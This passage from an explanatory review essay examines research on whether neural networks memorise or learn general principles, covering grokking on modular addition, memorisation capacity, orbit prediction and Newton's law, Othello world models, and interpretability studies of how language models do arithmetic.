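This is good evidence that learned features can remove much of the conflict, although Farné and his colleagues caution that depth alone may not be the reason. The task was also easier than the mathematical one because automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network could learn to recognise the photographs that needed memorising. In the mathematical model, nothing distinguishes a fact from an example of the rule, just as nothing in the sound of "go" shows that its past tense is irregular.

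### Learning addition from wrong sums

In a test using modular addition, the exceptions do look like the other examples. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a two-layer network on about 4,700 entries, half of the table for addition modulo 97. They replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. With no weight decay, the network learned nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and also got nearly all the test sums right.

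The network did this with two largely separate groups of units. Some units had weights that rose and fell regularly from one number to the next, as the circular method requires, and others did not. When Doshi and colleagues removed the least regular units first, the network lost the wrong answers it had memorised but stayed accurate on new sums. When they removed the most regular units first, it kept the memorised answers but lost its accuracy on new sums.

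With a moderate amount of weight decay, the network memorised only some of the wrong answers. With more, it memorised none and gave the correct sum even where the training data had a wrong one. It then scored 100% on the test set but matched only about 65% of the training answers. With still more weight decay, it learned the rule but then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

Correcting the training data is useful if the odd answers are mistakes. But the network can't distinguish mistakes from real exceptions, so the same weight decay would also remove irregular verb forms such as "went", and the network would produce "goed" instead.

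The rule and the exceptions are sometimes harder to separate. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks with a different type of unit on half of the table modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. At 80%, only about 1,280 of the 6,380 training answers were right, and the networks did badly on new sums. When Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights, accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

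Removing whole units helped much less, so in these networks the same units must have carried parts of both the rule and the memorised answers. Liu and Lu could separate the two only because they already knew that the rule uses regular waves, and nobody has comparable knowledge of most of what a language model learns.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes an even larger gap. Networks trained on heavily corrupted sums got 0.40% of answers right, but idealised networks built from the wave patterns in their weights got 95.8%. The original networks contained most of what the rule needs, and the researchers supplied the rest. The original networks had not learned the rule, because a learner holds a principle only if it can use it to settle cases, and they could not.

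Liu and Lu's networks also learned the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones, the opposite of what the work of Arpit and his colleagues suggests. The same happened with handwritten digits. Liu and Lu adjusted the weights using all the training examples at once, instead of a small batch at a time, and they suggest that wrong answers then have a larger effect on each early adjustment. Whether a network learns patterns before exceptions may therefore depend on how it is trained. The two studies agree more closely about size. Liu and Lu found that once a network was big enough to fit all its training answers, making it bigger either improved its accuracy on new sums or made no difference.

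### How much a language model can store

If storing exceptions takes spare weights, it matters how much each weight can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 symbols drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each symbol carries 11 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a string carries 704 bits.

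A model that has memorised a string can predict its symbols, so anyone with access to the model can record the string in fewer bits. If the model gives the right symbol a probability of one half, recording that symbol takes one bit instead of 11, a saving of ten. Morris and colleagues counted the bits saved this way as information stored in the model. They trained each model on larger and larger sets of strings until the total number of bits saved stopped rising.

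The limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights could store about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision went unused.

Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels and got 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per weight in a small set of weights added to an existing model. The 3.6 figure is therefore best read as the amount one kind of model stored after long training on one kind of data.

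Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text, which contains patterns they could learn. A model that completes "2 + 2 =" correctly may have worked out the answer, so they counted something as memorised only if a stronger reference model could not predict it equally well. With small collections of text, the models memorised nearly everything. As the collections grew towards the limit of what a model could store, its predictions on new text got worse. Once the text exceeded that limit, the models memorised individual passages less, and their predictions on new text improved rapidly.

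One explanation they offer is that a full model can fit more text only by using the same weights for what many passages have in common. They describe this as the point where grokking begins, though the change here comes from adding data, not from training for longer as in the clock-arithmetic networks.

Models trained on the largest collections could still complete some training passages from their openings, but they completed unseen passages almost as often, so most of these completions must have come from general knowledge of the language. However, Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from the text, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. A model can still memorise a famous speech that appears thousands of times in its training data.

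Large language models are trained on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text. Text compresses well, so the true fraction is larger, but the model could still have memorised only a small part of its training text.

Running out of room can't be the only reason networks generalise, though. Zhang and his colleagues used 50,000 photographs, and recording a random class for each takes about 166,000 bits. Their network had 1.6 million weights, so even at 0.78 bits per weight it could store more than seven times as much. It could have memorised every correct label, yet it still learned to recognise new photographs.

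## Does accurate prediction lead a network to the law behind the data?

Accurate prediction does not by itself lead a network to the law behind the data, because a narrower rule often predicts just as well. Researchers have studied this with simulated planets and with the board game Othello, where they know what produced the data. The networks make almost no mistakes on new examples of the task they were trained on. Researchers disagree about whether the networks have also learned the law, partly because they test for it in different ways.

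### Kepler and Newton

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse, with the sun at one of its two focal points. This let astronomers predict where a planet would be, but it didn't explain why planets move that way. Isaac Newton's law of gravity later did. It gives the force between two bodies as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, but it also covers cannonballs, the tides and the launch of a satellite to the moon, as MIT's article *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out.

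An astronomer using Kepler's ellipses and one using Newton's law would make nearly the same forecast for Mars, so the forecast can't show which of the two they used. A question about forces could show this, because Kepler's ellipses describe a planet's path but not the forces on it.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 would mean perfect predictions. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from predicting that the planets would stay still.

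The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict forces, using the eight planets of our solar system and supplying the true force at 1% of the positions. The network's predictions for the other positions were poor.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. A computer program then searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. The researchers ran this search on five samples and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. In another, the force rose and fell like a wave as the planet moved away from its star. Such a search always returns some formula, so the network probably wasn't computing the cosine of a cosine, but its predictions clearly didn't follow Newton's law.

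For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used a simple model that was given each system's true state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). It wasn't given Newton's law either. It estimated each force from the two training examples with the most similar states. The same search applied to its predictions found Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to recover it.

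The comparison isn't quite even, because the transformer had to work out the state from a list of positions. It couldn't have worked out a planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

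Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had similar trouble. Vafa and colleagues gave them a planet's positions and ten true force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text must have included Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and a hint might have helped, as it did in the tumour experiments.

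### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on a system's state. Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, called an inductive bias probe, of whether a network uses the state when it learns something new.

Their simplest example is a line with five positions. A player starts at position 1 and on each turn moves left, moves right or stays. The network sees only the list of moves and learns to predict the next one. Its state is the player's position, so "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" lead to the same state, position 2. The probe works as follows:

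1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random. Position 2 might get 1 and position 3 might get 0.
2. Take 100 examples and label each according to the state it ends in.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples.
4. Use the copy to label examples it hasn't seen.
5. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.
6. Compare the answers in pairs. Two examples that end in the same state should always get the same label, and two that end in different states should agree no more often than chance.

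The network can't have learned the random labels in advance, so the probe measures only how it generalises from a few examples. Both comparisons are necessary because a network that gave everything the same label would do perfectly on pairs with the same state but fail on pairs with different states.

For orbits, the researchers replaced the labels with numbers calculated from the state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

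They also used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The state is the arrangement of discs, and different orders of moves can produce the same arrangement.

Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer, which can look back at every earlier move, and four other kinds of network, which update a running memory after each move. After training, the networks' top choice was legal at least 99% of the time in Othello and always legal on the line. Their scores on the probe were much lower. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 means the answers carry no information about the state.

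| Network | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer with no earlier training on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

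The networks scored well on lines with two or three positions, but their scores fell as the lines got longer. In Othello, training on 20 million games didn't improve the transformer's score for boards in the same state, and it lowered the score for boards in different states.

Training to predict moves did help with more natural questions, though. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to identify which colour had more discs on the board. The one that had already learned to predict moves got 96% right, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch, so it must have learned something about the board that it could reuse.

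The random labels may make Othello networks look worse than they are. Two boards that differ by a single disc can get opposite labels, which would be odd for an ordinary question about Othello. A network that represented the board square by square might reasonably give similar boards the same label, and score lower on the probe as a result. But this doesn't explain why a network would give different labels to the same board.

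Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states by which moves are legal. On the line, the three middle positions allow the same moves, and in Othello, many different boards share the same legal moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't, and all five networks showed a similar gap in both games. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to predict the board itself, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

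This makes sense because the original training rewarded the networks only for predicting moves. The evidence isn't conclusive, since boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways.

### A board inside the network

Earlier research on Othello had suggested the opposite. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million random games, giving it only the list of squares played. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised the games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on the full range of games.

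They then looked for the board in the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. They trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. Unlike the inductive bias probe, this kind of probe doesn't change the network. At its best, it got only 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained transformer.

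A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. If the network used this board to choose moves, its moves should change to match. Its top choices averaged 2.68 errors per position before the change and 0.12 after, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones on the altered board. The method worked equally well for boards that could never occur in a real game, so the network can't simply have been relying on positions memorized in training.

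Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. This let them read the board with a simpler tool, a linear probe, which only multiplies the network's internal numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. The probe got up to 99.6% of squares right. They could also change the network's record of who owns a disc by adding a single set of numbers to its activity. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the same kind of probe works even on an Othello network with only one layer.

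### How both findings can be true

Li's group showed that a network uses an internal board to choose moves, while Vafa's group tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns a new task from a few examples. A network could use the board for moves but not for the new task, because its internal activity also contains information about which squares have been played, which discs have just changed colour and which moves are legal. Fine-tuning can pick up any of these that happens to fit the 100 examples.

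The Othello network has learned a principle for finding legal moves, since it can apply the rules to games that weren't in its training data, but it doesn't reliably use the state of the board for other purposes. Bassok and Holyoak's physics students had a similar problem when they moved to algebra.

Part of the dispute is about the term "world model", an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produced the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define it by what happens inside the network. Perfect performance isn't enough, because the state must also be recoverable from the internal activity in some simple way. They wouldn't say a program had a model of noughts and crosses if it predicted every board from a lookup table. Vafa and colleagues define the term by how the network learns, so the same network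 could meet one definition but not the other.

The Othello network doesn't always seem to need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network sometimes got the legal moves right earlier in its calculation than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Few squares are empty by then, so a heuristic may be enough. But altering the board still changed the network's moves in these late positions, so it seems to use both methods. These late shortcuts can't explain the low scores on the inductive bias probe, which used only the first ten moves. Other researchers have also described Othello networks, and language models doing arithmetic, as relying on many heuristics.

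### How the design affects which law a network learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to the orbit experiment. They argued that the network had missed Newton's law because of how Vafa's group had designed it, and they changed three things.

Liu and colleagues started with the coordinates. Vafa's group had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given the network an arbitrary symbol for each, so nothing in the input showed that interval 3,001 was next to interval 3,002. The clock-arithmetic networks also had to learn how arbitrary symbols related to one another, but they had only about a hundred. Liu's group found that Vafa's trained network had recovered only a rough map of space, in which points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Newton's law depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from a map like that.

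Using fewer intervals produced a better map. In a simpler experiment with waves, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to do equally well when the number of intervals doubled. The alternative to using intervals was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa's group had tried ordinary numbers and found that they worked less well than symbols. Liu and colleagues traced this to accumulating errors. To predict a long stretch of an orbit, the network must use its own earlier predictions as input, so each small error affects every later prediction. In their first version, the planet's predicted path often ended in the sun or went off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random errors to the past positions during training while still requiring the correct next position. With this change, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than symbols.

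The network still learned something closer to Kepler's laws than to Newton's, so Liu and colleagues also reduced the number of past positions it could look at from 100 to two.

Newton's law can predict a planet's next position from its last two if the time between them is short. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the star's gravity is also 1, and the network is given a position every 0.2 units of time. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line at the same speed, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the star by about 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places. To fit an ellipse, the network would need positions from more of the orbit.

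Liu and colleagues used linear probes to find out what each version had learned. They looked for the strength and direction of the force, which Newton's law gives, and for the length, width and orientation of the ellipse.

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The version that could take 100 positions as input also made better long-range predictions, because small errors matter less when a network fits a curve to many points. Anyone choosing between the two versions on accuracy alone would therefore have picked the one whose method was closer to Kepler's.

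These results show that a general-purpose network can learn to represent force, but the researchers made the task easier. They limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Every star in their data also had the same gravity, so the network learned how force changes with distance without having to learn how it depends on mass. It could not have predicted the next position accurately in Vafa's data, where the stars had different masses, because two positions aren't enough to work out how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls.

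### Was Newton's law the right thing to look for?

A network that fits ellipses has also learned a principle, in the sense used here, because it can use ellipses to predict where planets will be in solar systems it has never seen. Newton's law is a more general principle because it also covers forces and objects that aren't in orbit. The failure Vafa's group found is therefore better described as a failure to learn the more general principle than as evidence of memorisation. However, they didn't show that their network had learned Kepler's laws, and it might have made its predictions in a less tidy way.

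Working out forces also wouldn't have helped a network with this training task. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so an ellipse described each orbit exactly. Vafa's group calculated the positions without forces, using Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Working out forces might have been more useful if the data had included planets that disturbed each other's orbits, or falling objects alongside planets.

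Even with this explanation, the result is still important, because many researchers hope that networks trained to predict scientific data will learn the laws behind the data and apply them to new problems. In the orbit experiment, the network didn't learn the law, and its near-perfect predictions didn't reveal this.

### Does fine-tuning hide what a network has learned?

Fine-tuning may damage the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a network of the same size but kept its weights fixed. They used a linear probe to read the force from the network's internal activity and tested the probe on 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems. The probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated with the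 true forces at only 0.05.

A linear probe applied directly to the positions reached 0.45, so the network itself must have done much of the conversion from positions to forces. Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had removed information about speed and distance. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system better than the test that produced the five wrong formulas, for which Vafa's group describe using stars of between half and five times the sun's mass.

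The probe recovered Newton's law only approximately. Its readings were off by about 25% on average, and the formula that best fit them contained a 1/r² term plus an unexplained remainder. Liu's group could likewise read the force partly, but not precisely, from their network that could take in 100 positions. A network that predicts orbits may therefore contain a rough version of the force without having a general law of gravity.

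Fine-tuning can make a network look better than it is, as well as worse. Internò and colleagues tried to recover the energy in simulated supernovas from networks that had predicted the explosions badly. When they left the weights unchanged, the probe's average error was 140%. Full fine-tuning cut this to 18%, probably because the network learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning. Even when a probe can read the force from a network, that doesn't show that the network uses it. A stronger test would be to alter the representation of the force inside a network that predicts orbits, as Li's group did with the board in an Othello network, and check whether the predicted path changes to match.

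## Do language models compute answers by general procedures inside?

Language models do at least some arithmetic by procedures that cover many cases, but these procedures consist of many narrow parts, and researchers have decoded them mainly for small numbers. Addition is the best-studied example. Most two-digit sums probably appear in the training data, so a model could give correct answers from memory. Researchers therefore trace the calculation inside the model and then interfere with it, as Li's group did with the Othello board.

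### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They found the circuit each model used for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, then examined the circuit's individual units. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, about 200 units, or 1.5%, in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers.

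The researchers found that 91% of the important units responded to a simple pattern. One became active on subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. The researchers call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

Weak rules like these can together pick out a single answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one unit favours answers from 150 to 180, another 140 to 170, a third numbers ending in 8, and a fourth numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Only 158 fits all four, although no unit has done the subtraction.

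To test whether the 8-billion-weight Llama relied on these rules, Nikankin and his colleagues switched off all the units of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted that type's pattern, and by less on other problems. Other rules still supported the right answer, which is partly why accuracy didn't fall further.

In a sample of 100 problems, the ones the model got wrong matched more rules on average than the ones it got right. The researchers had also expected it to fail where too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, the rules supported the correct answer slightly less strongly.

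In saved versions of Pythia from different stages of training, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. This differs from grokking, in which a lookup table forms first. But the earliest version examined, from step 23,000 of 143,000, could already do arithmetic, so a lookup table could have formed and been replaced before then.

### Numbers on a helix

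Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method of addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98%.

These models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number. The rest goes round in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Numbers with the same last digit, such as 7, 17 and 27, share a position on the circle that repeats every 10.

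Adding two numbers then means adding their positions on each circle, much as the clock-arithmetic networks do. The table shows how this would work for 27 + 15.

| Circle repeats every | Position of 27 | Position of 15 | Position of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Even numbers |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Numbers ending in 2 or 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 | Numbers ending in 2 |
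| 100 | 27 | 15 | 42 | 42, or a number close to it |

A small error on the largest circle could turn 42 into 41 or 43, but the smaller circles rule those out.

To test whether GPT-J used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the first number changed, then overwrote its internal activity for that number with values calculated from the helix for the original number. This pushed the model back towards the original answer about 86% as strongly as inserting its own activity from the original sum did. Removing the helix did roughly as much damage as removing everything the model had recorded about the number.

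They could follow most of the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. They couldn't find out how the middle layers combine the two numbers, but they suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the clock-arithmetic networks.

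The helix also accounted for less of GPT-J's behaviour when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a very simple equation. The model may use other information about numbers for those tasks.

### Rough size and last digit

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds numbers. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's calculations using parts that are easier to interpret, then mapped which parts influenced which. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths.

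One path estimates the size of the answer. It adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95. The estimate can therefore be off by a few units without changing the answer.

Like the school method, the last-digit path relies on a stored result, that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But the model doesn't carry a 1 into the next column, because it gets the tens from the rough estimate.

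When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the calculation there too and found the same two paths as before. Claude had presumably learned the explanation from people's written explanations of addition, but training had given it a different way to add. Since Claude could state one rule while using another, a model's own account of its method is poor evidence of what it does.

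The model also used the stored result for 6 and 9 in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can find the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. Anthropic's researchers found that the model used the same part for this as for 36 + 59. When they replaced it with the part for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A lookup table of sums could give the year only if something else in the model recognised that the year depends on a sum.

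### August as the number eight

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more extensive case of reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does the same with weekdays and the 24-hour clock. Earlier research had shown that the model represents the months around a circle of 12, so it could have answered the month question by moving six places round that circle instead.

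The researchers tested this by copying the intermediate result from one question into another. When they copied it from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, which has the same position as 14 on every circle the model uses for these sums. If answers like 114 count as successes, the copying worked in over 60% of cases, and it never made the model name a month. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February.

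Twenty-eight units in one layer do most of the addition. When Feucht and her colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%, but switching off all the other units in that layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 units form groups that follow repeating cycles with lengths from 2 to 100. Two of the units track whether the answer is odd or even, and when those two were switched off, the model gave more weight to the numbers just above and below the right answer.

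Adding and converting are separate steps, so one can fail when the other succeeds. For example, 20 months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and subtracting 24 leaves 6. The model got this question wrong. On the month questions it answered wrongly, it had still reached the correct sum in 63% of the tests, but it had trouble turning a number like 30 into a month. It also couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, although the far smaller clock-arithmetic networks learned a harder version when trained only on that.

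This is the clearest evidence so far that a language model trained on ordinary text has a general procedure for addition. The same few units handle numbers, months, weekdays and hours, which separate tables of memorised answers would not explain. However, Feucht and her colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they didn't examine how the model converts the sum back into a month.

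### Do these findings conflict?

The findings mostly describe similar mechanisms at different levels of detail. The choice of models alone doesn't explain the differences, since Nikankin's group and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A unit that responds to even answers looks like a narrow heuristic when studied alone, but together with units that respond to last digits and rough sizes, it can be part of a system of circles that adds any two numbers in a certain range. Claude's two paths also fit this picture, since one gives the last digit and the other gives the approximate size.

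Researchers still disagree somewhat about how organised the rules are. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that no single algorithm organises them. Feucht and colleagues found more organisation, because the units for each circle combine to point to the correct position on it. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow for both possibilities, and suggest that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses at once. Rotation explained Llama's answers less well than GPT-J's.

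The findings may differ partly because the studies covered different operations. Nikankin and his colleagues studied all four operations and found that about 45% of the units important for each operation were specific to that operation. The other two groups concentrated on addition, which is particularly well suited to circular representations. These models may handle addition in a more orderly way than multiplication or division.

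The addition mechanism counts as a principle, but a narrower one than the method taught in school. Llama 3.1 has a single symbol for each whole number up to 999, and most of the sums analyzed use numbers up to 100. These studies don't show how a model would add two forty-digit numbers, which it would have to read in pieces.

### Where the procedures come from

A model could have learned its answers from documents that contain them or from documents that demonstrate a method. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this with two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical problems. The mathematical problems asked for the value of an expression such as (7 − 4) ×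 7, the slope of a line, or the solution of an equation for x.

The most direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, retrain the model, and see how much less likely the model became to give the same answer. Doing that for millions of documents would take too much computation, so the researchers estimated mathematically how the model's weights, and therefore its answers, would shift if a document counted slightly more in training. For each question, they ranked 5 million documents from the training text by this estimate. To check the method, they removed the highest-ranked examples from the data used to fine-tune a model and trained it again. Accuracy fell by more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

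The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical problem, even when it appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The answers to intermediate steps were usually missing from them too.

With the mathematical problems, by contrast, a document that influenced one slope problem tended to have a similar influence on other slope problems with different numbers. This pattern appeared in three of the four combinations of model and task. For most slope problems, the 100 most influential documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation. Individual documents also had less influence than in the factual case, which suggests that the model had combined many demonstrations.

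The researchers conclude that the models learn procedures from documents that use them, which is consistent with learning a principle. But the evidence has important limits. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, so some influential ones were probably missing. The problems were all simple types that the models could already solve at least 80% of the time. The estimate also left out the network's attention layers, which move information between words.

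Influence is based on how likely the model was to write the whole worked solution, not just the final number, so a document could rank highly partly because it sets out its working in a similar style. The shared influence was also within a single mathematical task, so it is not evidence of transfer to a different kind of problem.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes a more direct test, which changes the training data instead of tracing its effects afterwards. Researchers trained language models on abstract, structured data with no real-world content before training them on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early training improved later learning in several areas, which supports the idea that models can learn something from procedures apart from any accompanying facts.

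If memorised text and general procedures depend on partly different weights, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports an attempt to do this by removing weight components linked to memorised text. In one example, the original model continues a list of numbers that rises in tens to 197, drops to 008, and then goes on to 018, 028 and 038. The edited model also gets as far as 008 but continues with 019, 029 and 039. In another example, the edited model replaces a stock website message about saving an item with a different message on the same subject. An alternative way of editing the weights left the model repeating the word "measure". Removing the components preserved the pattern but not the exact text in both examples, though a handful of passages can't establish which broader abilities rely on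 those components.

### Can partial mechanisms add up to a principle?

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that language models can compute answers by general procedures, but that many mechanisms of varying reliability operate in them in parallel. They call such a system polyphonic, after music in which several independent voices sound at once. People usually assume that understanding has a single source, so that someone who can explain how to add can also add and spot mistakes. Queloz and Beckmann think this assumption works well enough for people but not for language models.

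On their account, a model understands a task if it has mechanisms that reflect the relevant structure of the subject, the case at hand activates them, the model applies them correctly, and they control the answer. A group of mechanisms can meet these conditions together even if none could alone. Claude, for example, needs both its estimate of "near 92" and the last digit to get the exact sum. Using a heuristic therefore doesn't by itself show that a model doesn't understand addition.

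A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a network lacks the right mechanism. In 2024 Vafa's group trained a network to predict a taxi's turns in Manhattan, and its errors implied streets that couldn't exist. They concluded that the network hadn't recovered the city's map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague, Freitas, have since found an accurate map inside the network, but that the network loses track of the taxi's position on it during long trips and detours. They haven't yet published their full analysis, but if it holds up, the network had learned the map and made errors in using it.

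Mancoridis and colleagues interpret such gaps differently. When they asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, it correctly answered that alternate lines must rhyme. But when asked to complete a poem, it used "out" and "soft" as a rhyme, and when asked whether those two words rhyme, it answered that they don't. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that anyone who really understood a rhyme scheme could also follow it.

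Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model had some understanding of rhyme, since it could explain the rule and recognise the mistake. It might have a mechanism for choosing rhymes that stayed inactive or that other mechanisms overruled, and we can't tell from its answers alone whether it does. That is a fair point about the cause, but GPT-4o still failed on that occasion to use the rule to write a rhyme, though it could use it to check one.

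A harder problem for their account is that it judges understanding over a chosen range of cases. The pupil who never carries would seem to understand addition as long as her sums needed no carrying. Queloz and Beckmann can answer that her method is shallow, because they also rate understanding by how accurate and general the mechanisms are. But then most of the disagreement is about how wide a range of cases the method handles, and deciding whether to call it "understanding" does little to settle that.

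The number of mechanisms doesn't matter for the distinction between facts and principles, since the school method also has several parts. A collection of heuristics may answer new cases correctly over a wide range or a very narrow one.

### Smaller and older models

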